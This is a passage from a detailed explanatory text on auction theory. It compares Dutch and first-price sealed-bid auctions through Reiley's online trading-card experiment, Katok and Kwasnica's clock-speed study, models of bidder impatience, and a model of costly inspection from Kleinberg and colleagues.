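Cox, Smith and Walker wrote that experiments had contradicted a testable implication of Vickrey's analysis. They traced the equivalence to the assumption that a theory of bidding can use the *normal form* of a game, which lists complete plans and their results, instead of the *extensive form*, which follows the game move by move.

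The experimenters built the match between stopping prices and sealed bids into their software, so no price data could contradict the theorem itself. The prediction of equal prices also assumes that people choose matching plans and carry them out, and the laboratory results contradict that assumption.

Under the two explanations from 1982, the equivalence would fail for different reasons. If bidders enjoy suspense, they care about something besides who wins and at what price, which violates a condition of the theorem. They may be bidding optimally in the Dutch auction, but it poses a different problem from the sealed-bid one. If bidders misjudge the risk of waiting, the theorem still applies, but they make a mistake. Better information should help these bidders, as it did in Fugger and colleagues' experiment, but it would not change the behaviour of people who enjoy the wait.

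Kagel and Levin asked more broadly in 1993 whether the gaps came from an uncontrolled element in the experiments or from a deeper failure of equilibrium theory. They compared sealed auctions in which the winner paid the highest, second-highest or third-highest bid. Theory predicts that people will bid below their value in first-price auctions and above it in third-price auctions. About 90% of first-price bids were below value, and nearly 90% of third-price bids were above it in groups of five. When Kagel and Levin increased the number of bidders from five to ten, all ten people in their first-price test raised their bids on average, as theory predicts. The participants understood the incentives well enough to respond in the right direction, though their exact bids were often wrong.

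In 1980 Smith responded to the criticism that laboratory conditions are artificial by asking whether the unrealistic feature is part of the theory. The theory of the Dutch auction does not include screens, diagrams or practice rounds, so if these change how people bid, the theory is incomplete. Artificial conditions are therefore not enough reason to dismiss the gap. Smith also argued that experimenters should test a result in the field once they can reproduce it in the laboratory. When Lucking-Reiley ran such a test with trading cards, the Dutch auctions earned more than the first-price ones, the reverse of the laboratory result. Katok and Kwasnica later linked this reversal to the speed of the clock.

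## Trading cards sold both ways on the internet

*Using Field Experiments to Test Equivalence between Auction Formats* (Reiley 1999) compared the two auctions in a real market. In 1995 Reiley, who then published as David Lucking-Reiley, sold pairs of matching collectible cards over the internet, one copy by first-price auction and the other by Dutch auction. The cards came from Magic, a fantasy game whose players buy and trade cards to build their own decks.

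Reiley could not assign values to collectors as a laboratory experimenter does, so he relied on pairs of matching cards, which should be worth about the same to them. Using a single seller also helped, because sellers' descriptions affect what buyers pay. Ockenfels, Reiley and Sadrieh's *Online Auctions* (2006) describes an experiment in which Jin and Kato bought baseball cards on eBay and had them professionally graded. Buyers were paying 23 to 54% more for cards that sellers described as mint or better, but those cards were of no higher quality.

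Whoever wins the first copy of a card has less reason to want the second, so bidding may be weaker in the second auction. Reiley therefore ran the comparison in both orders, with 87 pairs of cards in one experiment and 86 in the other.

Reiley's Dutch clock was extremely slow. Prices fell by about 5% a day, a rate that halves a price in about two weeks. Bidders knew that prices would fall, but Reiley did not tell them the exact steps.

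### A third more per card, but less than a tenth more money

The Dutch copy usually sold for more, whichever format came first:

| | 87-pair experiment | 86-pair experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the Dutch price was higher | 63 (72%) | 59 (69%) |
| Average log difference | 0.293 | 0.288 |
| The same difference as a percentage | 34% | 33% |
| Increase in total revenue | about 8% | about 6.5% |

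If each format had been equally likely to bring the higher price in every pair, a result this lopsided would occur less than once in a thousand experiments. That calculation somewhat overstates the evidence, because the same people bid on many cards, so the pairs are not independent. The order of the sales seems to have mattered little. If demand for second copies had been much weaker, the Dutch advantage would have been larger when the Dutch auction came first, but the log differences for the two orders are almost the same.

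Reiley reports that revenue was 30% higher in the Dutch auctions, the reverse of the earlier laboratory gap. This figure is easy to misread because it is an average of log differences, which gives every card the same weight. The log difference for a pair is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the Dutch price to the first-price auction price. A card that sells for $1.40 instead of $1 therefore counts as much as one that sells for $28 instead of $20.

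Suppose a seller has ten cards. Nine sell for $1 each in a first-price auction and $1.40 in a Dutch auction, and the tenth sells for $35 in both. The average log difference is 0.30, but total revenue is only 8% higher in the Dutch auction ($47.60 versus $44). Reiley's cards must have followed a similar pattern, with smaller percentage gaps on the cards that sold for more in the first-price auction.

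In the 87-pair experiment, Dutch prices were higher than first-price ones by an average of 38 cents, or about $33 in total. This is 8% of the first-price revenue if that revenue was $413.25. A scan of the article appears to show $431.25, which does not fit an average difference of 38 cents. Two digits are probably transposed, but confirming this would require a clean copy.

The log average is suitable for testing the theory, which predicts no gap for any card, whatever its price. A seller choosing between the formats would care more about the 8%.

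### Twice as many buyers

About twice as many people took part in the Dutch auctions as in the sealed-bid auctions, 63 against 32 in one experiment and 88 against 42 in the other. The counts are not strictly comparable, because Reiley had to count participants differently in the two formats. Everyone who takes part in a sealed-bid auction submits a bid, but in a Dutch auction only the buyer does.

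Extra bidders can raise the price a good deal. In Vickrey's model with uniform values, the average price is (N − 1)/(N + 1), so doubling the number of bidders has these effects:

| Bidders in the first-price auction | Average price | Average Dutch price with twice as many bidders | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 80% |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 30% |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 11% |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 5% |

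If four people wanted a typical card in the first-price auction and eight wanted it in the Dutch auction, the extra bidders alone would produce a gap about as large as the one Reiley found. The totals of 32 and 63 people don't show whether this happened, because each person may have wanted only some of the 87 cards.

Part of the increase depends on bidders knowing how many rivals they face. With eight bidders instead of four, the highest value averages 0.89 instead of 0.80. If the bidders still expect three rivals, they bid three-quarters of their value, and the average price rises by 11%. It rises by the full 30% only if they expect seven rivals and bid seven-eighths of their value.

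Nobody violates the equivalence in either case. The same eight people would have paid the same prices in a first-price auction, provided they had the same beliefs about their rivals. The theorem compares one group of bidders under two sets of rules, whereas Reiley's buyers could choose which sales to enter. Ockenfels and colleagues, including Reiley, later listed control over entry among the controls he gave up by leaving the laboratory.

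Entry also matters in other comparisons of selling methods. In *Why Do Sellers (Usually) Prefer Auctions?*, Bulow and Klemperer (2009) study the sale of a company when taking part is costly. They compare a simple auction with a process in which potential buyers decide one after another whether to join the bidding. The sequential process is always more efficient, but early buyers can bid high to deter later ones. The auction attracts more entry and therefore usually earns the seller more. Neither method is a Dutch auction, but the result shows that a seller's choice of format can affect revenue by changing who takes part.

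It is less clear why a falling price would attract more bidders. A sale that lasts for weeks gives people longer to notice it, and some may have been curious about an unfamiliar format. Reiley also found that English and second-price auctions raised roughly equal revenue. If open auctions generally attracted more bidders, English prices should have been higher too, so the cause was probably more specific to the Dutch sales.

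### The same people's bids

Reiley could match 38 Dutch bids to a sealed bid by the same person for the same card, and the Dutch bid was higher in 30 of the 38 pairs. Having more bidders in the Dutch auctions can't explain this unless people noticed the extra bidders, because otherwise each person would have bid the same in both formats.

This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems that individuals behaved differently. A Dutch auction reveals a bidder's stopping price only if that bidder wins, so the 38 Dutch bids are all winning bids, while the sealed bids they are matched with include losing ones.

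To see how much this can matter, suppose four people value a card equally but are unsure what to bid. Each picks a random number for the first-price auction and another, from the same range, for the Dutch auction, so the format doesn't affect how anyone bids. The winning Dutch bid is the highest of four random numbers, and the winner's sealed bid is a fifth. That fifth number is the highest of the five only one time in five, so the winner's Dutch bid beats their own sealed bid 80% of the time, close to Reiley's 79% (30 out of 38).

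Real collectors were surely less erratic than that. If some people consistently want a card more than others, winning depends less on luck, and the bias is smaller. But the bias is always in the same direction, and the count of 38 does not correct for it.

The missing cases would be bidders who offered more in the sealed-bid auction than they planned to pay in the Dutch one. Suppose Ben bids $5 for a card in the sealed-bid auction, and somebody else buys another copy in the Dutch auction at $4. If Ben was following the Dutch auction, he was planning to pay less than $4 there. But he never made a Dutch bid, so he cannot be one of the 38. A balanced count would have to include people like Ben, which would require knowing who was still watching when each card sold.

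Even if individual bids did rise, entry could still explain the increase. Ockenfels and colleagues note that a bidder who expects more competition does best to bid more. If collectors thought that the Dutch auctions had more bidders, they had a good reason to stop the clock early, and they would also have raised their sealed bids if they had expected as many rivals there.

### Waiting, price steps and other sales

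The theorem also requires that waiting cost nothing. Bidders in laboratory auctions wait only seconds for the next price, but Reiley's bidders had to come back another day. Carare and Rothkopf (2005), in *Slow Dutch Auctions*, argue that the cost of returning explains part of the higher revenue. They first model a single bidder's decision and then a game among several bidders. In the game, the seller's expected revenue rises with the cost of returning when that cost is within a certain range.

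A fixed inconvenience of this kind would affect cheap cards most. Waiting a day saves 5 cents on a $1 card and a dollar on a $20 card. Someone who would pay 10 cents to avoid coming back tomorrow has no reason to wait for the cheap card, however small the risk of losing it, but may well wait for the expensive one. This fits Reiley's revenue figures, where the percentage gap was smaller on more expensive cards. Nakajima's proposed test for impatience relies on the same pattern.

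The pattern could have causes other than the cost of waiting, though. The entry table predicts the same pattern if fewer people bid on cheap cards, because extra bidders raise the price most when there are few bidders. Reiley's cards also differed in more than price, and expensive cards may have attracted more experienced buyers.

The unannounced price steps matter less. Suppose Ada would like to pay $5.00, and the price drops from $5.20 one day to $4.94 the next. She has to choose one of those prices, while in the first-price auction she could have bid $5.00. If every bidder in her position took the higher price, 5% steps would raise prices by 2 or 3% on average. That is small compared with a gap of a third per card, but it is a noticeable part of an 8% rise in total revenue. Bidders who did not know the next price also could not tell exactly how much they would save by waiting.

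The sales were not isolated either. Ockenfels and colleagues point out that on the internet, the same seller or a competitor may also be offering substitutes for an item or things that go with it. Over two weeks, a collector could see what a card sold for elsewhere and revise a planned stopping price, whereas a bidder can't revise a sealed bid once the seller has opened it. Each experiment also included a second copy of every card, so a buyer who missed the first might hope to get the other.

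Dutch and sealed-bid auctions can also differ when a seller offers dozens of different cards. Suppose Ada has $20 to spend and would like any of four cards at about $10 each. If sealed bids on all four are due at the same time, she may bid on only two so that she doesn't win more than she can afford. If the four prices fall together, she can watch them all and stop buying when her money runs out. The Dutch auctions then have more competition for each card, even though the same people are present and nobody minds waiting. This doesn't contradict the equivalence theorem, which covers the sale of one object on its own.

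### Explanations that rely on psychology

Loss aversion could explain a gap in revenue even if the same bidders had attended both sales. Balzer and colleagues cite Reiley's result as evidence that the Dutch auction tends to earn more, and they attribute this to loss-averse bidders growing more attached to the item. They suggest that a slow clock gives bidders' expectations more time to adjust, though their model still predicts higher revenue from the Dutch auction when expectations lag behind new information. This fits the direction of the gap on the cards, but Reiley did not measure what bidders expected, and loss aversion alone does not explain why twice as many people came.

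The high starting price might also have made a card seem more valuable than in a sealed sale. Psychologists call the pull of a number people have just seen *anchoring*. Ivanova-Stenzel and Seres (2019), in *Are Strategies Anchored?*, tested it in the laboratory with private values. In first-price auctions, people bid more after seeing an upper limit on bids, and even after seeing a random group number. In Dutch auctions, however, the starting price had a negative effect. They also found that the usual laboratory ranking, with Dutch revenue below first-price revenue, depended heavily on the size of the anchor.

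Anchoring of this sort therefore seems unlikely to have raised Reiley's Dutch prices. But the students in the laboratory knew what the item was worth to them. Collectors had to judge a card's worth for themselves, so they may have responded differently to the seller's starting price, taking it as information about the market.

Uncertainty about a card's resale value does not help explain the gap either. If collectors had reacted like the students in Levin and colleagues' experiment, who overpaid less on the Dutch clock, the cards would have sold for less in the Dutch auctions than in the sealed-bid ones.

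### Restoring some of the control

Later experimenters combined a real online market with assigned values. Ockenfels and colleagues describe a 2005 study in which Ockenfels recruited eBay users through posters and email, told each one privately what an item would be worth to them, and had them bid on eBay. The losers' final bids were close to their assigned values, as theory predicts for eBay's rules, which resemble those of a second-price auction.

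A Dutch version of that study could keep the daily price cuts while controlling who takes part, what the item is worth to them and what they know about the price steps. The same number of people would face each format, which would separate the effect of entry from the other explanations. Katok and Kwasnica took the opposite approach, using a slow clock in the laboratory.

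## Changing the speed of the clock

The early experiments and the card sales gave opposite results on which format earns more, but their clocks also ran at very different speeds. Price cuts came seconds apart in the laboratory and about a day apart in Reiley's sales. Katok and Kwasnica therefore ran an experiment varying only the speed of the clock. They circulated their findings in 2002 and published them in 2008.

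### Three clocks and a sealed-bid auction

Three bidders competed for a fictitious item in each auction. Each bidder's value for the item was equally likely to be any whole number of tokens from 1 to 100, and a token was worth 10 cents. The Dutch price started at 100 tokens and fell by 5 tokens every 1, 10 or 30 seconds. Other participants bid in first-price auctions instead.

Each of the four treatments had 36 participants, who each played 21 auctions. They bid only against people in their own group of six, so each treatment produced six independent averages. Every treatment used the same item values.

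| | 1-second clock | 10-second clock | 30-second clock | Sealed bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average revenue, in tokens | 58.9 | 62.9 | 66.6 | 64.9 |
| Difference from sealed bids | −9% | −3% | +3% | |
| p-value of the difference | 0.0022 | 0.0411 | 0.0649 | |
| Sales won by the bidder with the highest value | 85% | 88% | 90% | 89% |
| Average length, in seconds | 53 | 94 | 264 | 19 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the auction format had no effect. Each of the six groups with the fastest clock brought in less than all six groups with sealed bids, which gives a p-value of 0.0022, the lowest possible for this test with six groups on each side. The evidence that the slowest clock brings in more than sealed bids is weaker, because its p-value of 0.0649 is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

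The size of the price steps also makes this second comparison less certain. Dutch bidders could buy only at multiples of 5 tokens, while sealed bids could be any whole number. If Dutch bidders always rounded up to the next multiple of 5, paying 65 tokens when they wanted to pay 62, for example, rounding alone would add about 2 tokens to the Dutch price, more than the slow clock's lead of 1.7. Rounding can't explain the differences between the three clocks, which all used the same steps. The experiment's firmest result is that revenue rose by 13% from the fastest clock to the slowest.

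The fastest auctions lasted 53 seconds on average, which must include more than the time the price spent falling. At 5 tokens a second, the price takes about 8 seconds to fall to 59, and participants had only 5 extra seconds beforehand to look at their values.

### Slow reactions

Slow reactions probably don't fully explain why the fastest clock brought in less than sealed bids. The gap of 6 tokens corresponds to a delay of 1.2 seconds, which is long for someone waiting to press a button. Bidders who kept missing their price should also have learned to press earlier, but Katok and Kwasnica found no significant change in the gap between the first ten rounds and the last ten (p = 0.22). They don't regard this as proof that nobody reacted late, but the 10-second clock gave everyone ample time to press and still brought in less than sealed bids.

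The early experimenters favoured misjudged risk as the explanation, but that does not obviously depend on the clock's speed. A bidder who underestimates the chance that a rival will press next should make much the same mistake on any of these clocks. Bidders might reason worse with one second per price than with 10. But revenue rose by another 6% between 10 seconds and 30, and it is hard to see why the extra time would improve their reasoning much.

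### A model of impatient bidders

Katok and Kwasnica explain the pattern by adding impatience to the earlier suspense model. Waiting is exciting, but it also takes time that bidders would rather spend elsewhere. They therefore subtract a cost of time, c(t), from the enjoyment, a(t), so the winner gets

v − b + a(t) − c(t),

and a losing bidder gets a(t) − c(t).

Suppose the price falls steadily from 1 to 0 over d seconds. Enjoyment builds up at a/d per second, so it depends only on how far the price has fallen, and a complete fall is worth a to the bidder at any speed. Time costs the bidder c per second, so a complete fall costs cd, which is higher when the clock is slower.

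With N risk-neutral bidders and values uniform from 0 to 1, the stopping price follows as in the suspense model. There, each unit by which the price fell brought suspense worth s. Here it brings a net benefit of a − cd, so the bidder stops at the price p where

(v − p)(N − 1)/p = 1 + a − cd,

which gives

p = (N − 1)v/(N + a − cd).

The first-price bid is still (N − 1)v/N. The Dutch stopping price equals this bid only if d = a/c. On a faster clock, enjoyment outweighs the cost of time and bidders stop later than in the standard theory, while on a slower clock the cost outweighs enjoyment and they stop earlier. The 2002 working paper gives a different formula, (N − 1 − a + cd)v/N, which also matches the first-price bid at d = a/c but gives the wrong stopping prices at other speeds. The published article has the correct formula.

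Katok and Kwasnica fitted the published formula to their data, adding a factor for the general tendency to bid too much, which they estimated at 25%. The table rescales their estimates to a price range of 1 and leaves this factor out of the stopping prices.

| Time for the price to fall from 1 to 0 | Enjoyment, a | Cost of time, cd | Stopping price at value 0.6 | Predicted gap from sealed bids | Actual revenue gap |
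|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.37 | −8% | −9% |
| 200 seconds | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.38 | −4% | −3% |
| 600 seconds | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.42 | +6% | +3% |

By these estimates, the two formats would earn the same if the clock ticked about every 19 seconds.

### Are the estimates believable?

The model fits the gaps fairly well, but three speeds are a weak test of a formula with two adjustable numbers for time. A better test is whether those numbers are plausible. Katok and Kwasnica read them as 0.27 tokens of enjoyment per tick and a time cost of $5.15 an hour, and find them reasonable. But their formula measures enjoyment and cost per token of price, and the price falls 5 tokens with every tick, so the formula implies figures five times as large.

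Participants would then value their time at about $26 an hour, which is high but not absurd for people who earned an average of $25 in sessions of 60 to 100 minutes. Katok and Kwasnica note that their estimate may be too high because the Dutch auction reveals only the winner's stopping price, and winners may be unusually impatient. The enjoyment is harder to believe, because a fall from 100 to 59 tokens on the fastest clock would give each bidder about $1.10 worth of pleasure in 8 seconds, while the average participant earned only about 70 cents per auction.

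The enjoyment term probably also reflects other reasons for waiting too long. Cox, Smith and Walker had already rejected the suspense model after tripling the payoffs, though their test was not strong. Fugger and colleagues later found that displaying the odds removed the gap between the formats, which would be surprising if bidders were waiting because they enjoyed the suspense.

Adam, Krämer and Weinhardt (2012) measured excitement more directly in *Excitement Up! Price Down! Measuring Emotions in Dutch Auctions*, recording bidders' heart rates and skin conductance at different clock speeds. Bidders on fast clocks were more excited and waited longer before buying. According to a press release on the study (Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, 2013), more than 90 people took part, and the faster fall led to lower final prices.

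These measurements show arousal, which is not necessarily enjoyment. Losing affected bidders more strongly than winning, so a racing heart may be a sign of fear that somebody else will press first, which would be a reason to buy sooner. The speed of the clock also changes how long people have to think, so the experiment cannot show that excitement caused the delay.

### Charging bidders for time

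Experimenters can charge bidders for time instead of guessing what it is worth to them. Hafalir, Kesten and colleagues did this in *When speed is of essence* (2026), using Dutch auctions with two or five bidders and values from 0 to 50. The price fell by 1 point a second, and each second reduced the winner's profit by either 0.9% or 1.9% of the difference between value and price. A higher charge should make people buy earlier, at higher prices.

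| Average Dutch price | Predicted, low charge | Predicted, high charge | Actual, low charge | Actual, high charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two bidders | 17.9 | 21.6 | 21.1 | 20.6 |
| Five bidders | 33.6 | 34.3 | 37.6 | 36.3 |

The higher charge did not raise prices with either number of bidders. The predictions account for the values participants drew, so an unlucky draw does not explain the result.

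Hafalir and colleagues still consider the bids consistent with a cost of time. Bids averaged 4.85 points above the level predicted if bidders ignore time, but only 2.52 points above the level predicted if they take it into account. But people also overbid in first-price auctions, where a higher bid saves no time, so without a sealed-bid treatment the experiment cannot separate impatience from ordinary overbidding. Comparing the two charges is the better test, and it does not support the theory.

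### Coming back tomorrow

The laboratory estimates do not apply to a clock as slow as Reiley's. The model assumes that bidders sit through the entire auction, but a card collector can close the website and come back. Under that assumption, waiting a day for the next price would cost a bidder more than $600 at $26 an hour.

Carare and Rothkopf therefore attach the cost to the return visit. Suppose a card is worth $10 to Ada. It costs $6.00 today and will cost $5.70 tomorrow, and there is a 4% chance that somebody else will buy it overnight. She gains $4.00 if she buys now. Coming back gives her a 96% chance of gaining $4.30, or $4.13 on average. She should wait only if she values the time and trouble of a second visit at less than 13 cents.

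Unlike the cost of sitting through an auction, Ada can avoid the cost of coming back by buying today or giving up on the card. When coming back is free, Carare and Rothkopf's game has two symmetric equilibria. The bidders' payoffs are the same in both, and so is the seller's.

A slow auction can also drive bidders away. Katok and Kwasnica did not let participants leave, but they point out that in a real sale, people with low values might stay out to avoid the wait, which could reduce revenue. Reiley's slow auctions attracted more people, so the burden of taking part cannot have deterred many bidders there.

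### What speed explains about the earlier results

Clock speed can account for the direction of both earlier gaps. The clocks in the early laboratory studies ran at speeds between those of Katok and Kwasnica's 1-second and 10-second clocks, and the gaps of 3 to 5% in those studies also lie between the 9% and 3% that the two clocks produced. A slower clock then reversed the ranking in the laboratory, as in the card sales, with the same kind of participants and the same assigned values. Reiley had suggested that people may behave differently in a laboratory and in a real market. Katok and Kwasnica reply that, given this reversal, the card sales alone do not support his criticism.

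Speed explains the size of the field effect much less well. The slowest laboratory clock raised revenue by 3% over sealed bids, while Dutch prices for the cards were on average about a third higher per card. The contrast is smaller for total revenue, which was 6.5 to 8% higher in the Dutch card sales. Reiley's clock was nearly 3,000 times slower than the slowest laboratory clock, and his sales differed in other ways, including the number of buyers. Katok and Kwasnica call speed a plausible explanation but say they cannot attribute his result to it.

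### Why sellers still use fast clocks

Flower markets run fast clocks, even if slow ones raise the price, because the seller's time is also valuable. In the experiment, revenue was about 900 tokens per hour of auction time with the 30-second clock and about 4,000 with the 1-second clock. Aalsmeer has to sell thousands of lots a day before the flowers wilt.

Wilting also changes how buyers bid. Katok and Kwasnica argue in their working paper that when delay reduces the object's value, a Dutch auction ends at a lower price than a quick sealed-bid auction. By the time the clock reaches a florist's planned price, the flowers are worth less to the florist, who then has a reason to wait for a lower price.

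A fast clock also costs the seller less when there are many bidders, because each bidder can't wait long without a high risk of losing to another. Under the estimates above, the fastest clock lowers the price by 8% with three bidders, 2.5% with ten, and 0.5% with fifty.

Fish markets in Honolulu and Sydney save time in another way. The auctioneer starts at an intermediate price and raises it if anybody bids. If nobody does, the price falls until somebody bids, and other buyers can then challenge that bid and push the price up again. In an experiment by Hafalir and colleagues with two bidders and fictitious fish, this format shortened the average sale from about 30 seconds to 20 but brought lower prices than the Dutch auction.

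### The condition that time breaks

Milgrom's theorem assumes that payoffs depend only on who wins and at what price. Impatience violates this condition, as does enjoyment of suspense. If bidders' stopping prices equal their sealed bids, the two auctions still produce the same winner and price, however slow the clock is. But a higher stopping price can end a Dutch auction sooner, while a higher sealed bid saves no time.

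Bidders in Katok and Kwasnica's model are risk-neutral and have independent private values, as in Vickrey's bid formula. They still bid differently in the two auctions unless the clock runs at the speed where enjoyment and impatience cancel out, so neither risk aversion nor related values causes this failure.

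## Bidders who must pay to learn what the object is worth

Bidders may have to spend money to learn what an object is worth to them. A firm that wants to buy another company first examines its accounts, contracts and technology. Kleinberg, Waggoner and Weyl (2016), in *Descending Price Optimally Coordinates Search*, cite press reports that such an examination typically costs 20 to 40% of the deal's size when a large technology company buys a start-up. If bidders can put off this expense until the sale is under way, the Dutch and first-price auctions are no longer equivalent.

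### Two firms and one company

Suppose Ada and Ben each run a firm that might buy a small software company. If the company's product fits a firm's systems, the company is worth 100 million dollars to that firm; otherwise it is worth nothing. Each firm has a 50% chance of a fit, independent of the other's. A firm can find out whether the product fits only by paying 10 million dollars for an inspection, which its rival cannot observe. The seller deals only with firms that have inspected, and both firms are risk neutral.

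In a first-price auction, each firm has to decide whether to inspect before it knows whether it can win. If Ada finds a value of 100, she can win with a tiny bid whenever Ben has found nothing, so the discovery is worth at least 50 to her on average. She finds that value half the time, so inspecting gives her an average of at least 25 for a cost of 10. Ben reasons the same way, so both inspect. A quarter of the time both find a value of 100, and one of them has paid for an inspection but doesn't get the object.

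Inspections would cost less if Ada inspected first and Ben inspected only if she found nothing. The chance of the company going to a firm that can use it would still be 75%, but the average number of inspections would fall from 2 to 1.5.

A Dutch auction achieves this without anyone organising it. Each firm waits for the price to fall to a level it has chosen and then inspects. If Ada inspects first and finds a value of 100, she buys at once, and Ben saves his 10 million. If she finds nothing, the price keeps falling and Ben inspects later.

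As the price falls in a Dutch auction, bidders learn that no one has bid yet. When their information is fixed, this doesn't change their strategy, because a sealed bidder already chooses a bid knowing that it matters only if no rival bids higher. Here, though, Ben can use what he learns to decide whether to pay for an inspection. He can plan to "inspect if the company is still unsold at 30", which is impossible in a first-price auction, although he can copy any sealed-bid plan in the Dutch auction by inspecting before the clock starts. Strategic equivalence therefore fails even though both firms are risk neutral and have independent private values.

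### The strike price

Kleinberg and colleagues describe each bidder by a *strike price*, the highest guaranteed price at which an inspection is still worth its cost. If v is the unknown value and c the cost of inspecting, the strike price σ solves

E[max(v − σ, 0)] = c,

where E stands for the average. For Ada this is ½ × (100 − σ) = 10, so σ = 80. At a guaranteed price of 80 she would gain 20 half the time, which just covers the inspection. At 90 she would gain 10 half the time, which would not.

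The name comes from options trading. Ada could raise the 10 million from an investor by promising to hand over any of the company's value above 80. The investor would receive 20 half the time, so the deal is fair. The investor's money would cover Ada's inspection cost, but the company would be worth only min(v, σ) to her, which is 80 or 0.

The deal is fair only if Ada always buys when she finds a value above 80 million. If she finds such a value and doesn't buy, the investor has paid for the inspection and gets nothing back. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a bidder's average gain, before subtracting the price, is at most the average of min(v, σ) over the cases in which the bidder gets the object. The two are equal only if a bidder who finds a value above σ always gets the object. In the sealed auction, a quarter of the time one of the firms finds a value above σ but loses, which wastes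 20 million. The average loss is therefore 5 million, which equals the cost of the half inspection that the Dutch auction saves on average.

### A Dutch auction with costs and a first-price auction without them

The main theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues matches the equilibria of a Dutch auction with inspection costs to those of a Dutch auction in which each bidder knows min(v, σ) for free. In matching equilibria, every bidder has the same average gain and the seller has the same average revenue. Bidders in the second auction have nothing to learn, so Vickrey's equivalence applies to it, and a first-price auction can take its place.

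Suppose a bidder with value x bids β(x) in the cost-free auction. In the auction with costs, a firm inspects when the clock reaches β(σ). If its value v is at least σ, it buys immediately. If v is lower, it waits to buy until the price falls to β(v). Either way, the buyer pays β(min(v, σ)), the same price a bidder with value min(v, σ) would pay in the cost-free auction.

Ada does not inspect at 80, because she would gain nothing on average at that price. She holds out for less, as a first-price bidder with a value of 80 would. With only two possible values, the cost-free equilibrium is random, so each firm picks an inspection price between 0 and 40 by chance. The odds are such that each firm does equally well at every price in that range:

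| Ada inspects at | Chance that Ben has not bought by then | Average gain if she gets to inspect | Average gain before the sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 20 | 20 |
| 20 | 67% | 30 | 20 |
| 0 | 50% | 40 | 20 |

At 20, for example, she has a half chance of gaining 80 and pays 10 to inspect, so she gains 30 on average.

### How much the clock saves

No procedure can do better on average than the highest min(v, σ) among the bidders, even one run by a planner who knows every bidder's odds and costs and can order them to inspect. A planner reaches this limit with Martin Weitzman's 1979 rule, under which bidders inspect in order of strike price, highest first, until one finds a value above all the remaining strike prices. A symmetric equilibrium of the Dutch auction also reaches the limit if the bidders' prospects are alike and their private information is independent. If either condition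 fails, every equilibrium still achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the limit. If the information is independent, the later bound of about 86.5% that Jin and Lu proved for first-price auctions should also apply to the Dutch auction.

The saving grows with the number of bidders. In the table, the total gain is the company's value to its buyer minus all inspection costs, in millions. In a sealed auction with five or ten firms, it is no longer profitable for all of them to inspect. In the symmetric equilibrium, each firm inspects with probability 66% when there are five firms and 33% when there are ten.

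| Firms | Total gain, first-price | Total gain, Dutch | Revenue, first-price | Revenue, Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55 | 60 | 25 | 20 |
| 3 | 57.5 | 70 | 50 | 40 |
| 5 | 53.5 | 77.5 | 53.5 | 65 |
| 10 | 50.5 | 79.9 | 50.5 | 79.1 |

With ten firms, the sealed auction leads to 3.3 inspections on average, and 17% of the time no firm discovers that it can use the company. The Dutch auction averages only two inspections and almost always finds a buyer.

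Sealed bidding can lose nearly all of the possible gain when successes are rare. Suppose thousands of firms each have a one-in-a-thousand chance that the company is worth 1,000 million to them, and an inspection costs 0.9 million. Inspecting one firm at a time until one succeeds takes 1,000 inspections on average and leaves a gain of 100 million. If the firms must all decide at once, the gain is highest when about 105 of them inspect, and it is then only 5 million. Kleinberg and colleagues show that in examples of this kind, the share of the possible gain that a simultaneous auction can achieve may be arbitrarily close to zero.

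Their more realistic calculations give smaller losses. In a model of start-up sales with five bidders and inspection costs averaging a third of the value, a sealed second-price auction lost 3% of the achievable gain and the Dutch auction lost 0.01%. With two bidders, both lost about 1%. In a model based on estimates from US timber auctions, where information costs about 2% of the typical value, the second-price auction lost 2.5% and the Dutch auction 0.02%. They left out the first-price auction because the second-price auction, also a simultaneous format, is at least as efficient in this setting.

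Vickrey objected that a Dutch auction can give the object to the wrong bidder when bidders differ. The models behind these figures include such differences, and the resulting loss is nearly always below 1%, usually far less than the loss from badly coordinated inspections.

However, the theory treats inspections as instantaneous, while examining a company takes weeks. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that they largely ignore timing. A seller would have to either lower the price very slowly, which brings back the losses from delay, or stop the clock for each inspection, which would reveal that somebody is interested.

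### Which format earns more

The seller of the software company earns more from sealed bids when there are two or three firms and more from the Dutch auction when there are five or ten. With few firms, every firm inspects before submitting a sealed bid. Because the inspection cost is already spent, it does not lower the bids, and a successful firm competes as a bidder with a value of 100. In the Dutch auction, the same firm competes as if its value were 80. With many firms, the sealed auction discourages inspection, and firms expect no profit from it. The seller then bears the cost of every wasted inspection through lower revenue.

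Two papers with different models reach opposite conclusions about which auction earns more revenue. In *Information acquisition during a Dutch auction* (Miettinen, 2013), bidders have independent private values. Each starts out uninformed with a certain probability and can secretly pay to learn their value while the price falls. With a large number of bidders, the Dutch auction earns more than the first-price auction. In *Information acquisition during a descending auction* (Gretschko and Wambach, 2014), bidders start with different rough estimates of their values, and learning more is worth more to them in the Dutch auction than in the first-price auction. If learning costs little enough, the Dutch auction is more efficient, meaning that buyers and seller gain more in total, but a seller who cares only about revenue would choose the first-price auction because it earns more.

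### When a bidder may buy without inspecting

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that nobody can buy the object without inspecting it, which is realistic for a company but not for a used car. If the seller of the software company dropped this requirement, Ada might buy without inspecting at a low price. Half the time, an inspection at price p saves her from paying p for a worthless company, so it is worth p/2 to her. When p is below 20 million, that is less than the 10 million the inspection costs.

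A planner may then want the last uninspected bidder to take the object blind, and a Dutch auction does not always bring this about. The guarantee that Kleinberg and colleagues can prove falls to about 32% of the achievable gain. Gretschko and Simon (2024), in *An Efficient Dynamic Mechanism with Covert Information Acquisition*, prove a much tighter bound for a narrower case. In their model, every bidder has a private estimate, the errors in these estimates follow the same symmetric distribution, and inspection costs every bidder the same moderate amount c. In a Dutch auction, bidders then inspect in the ideal order, starting with the highest estimate. The only possible mistake is that the last bidder inspects unnecessarily, so the average loss is at most c. In an English auction, bidders with low estimates inspect first, and with n bidders the loss can reach (n − 1)c.

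### Paying to learn about a rival

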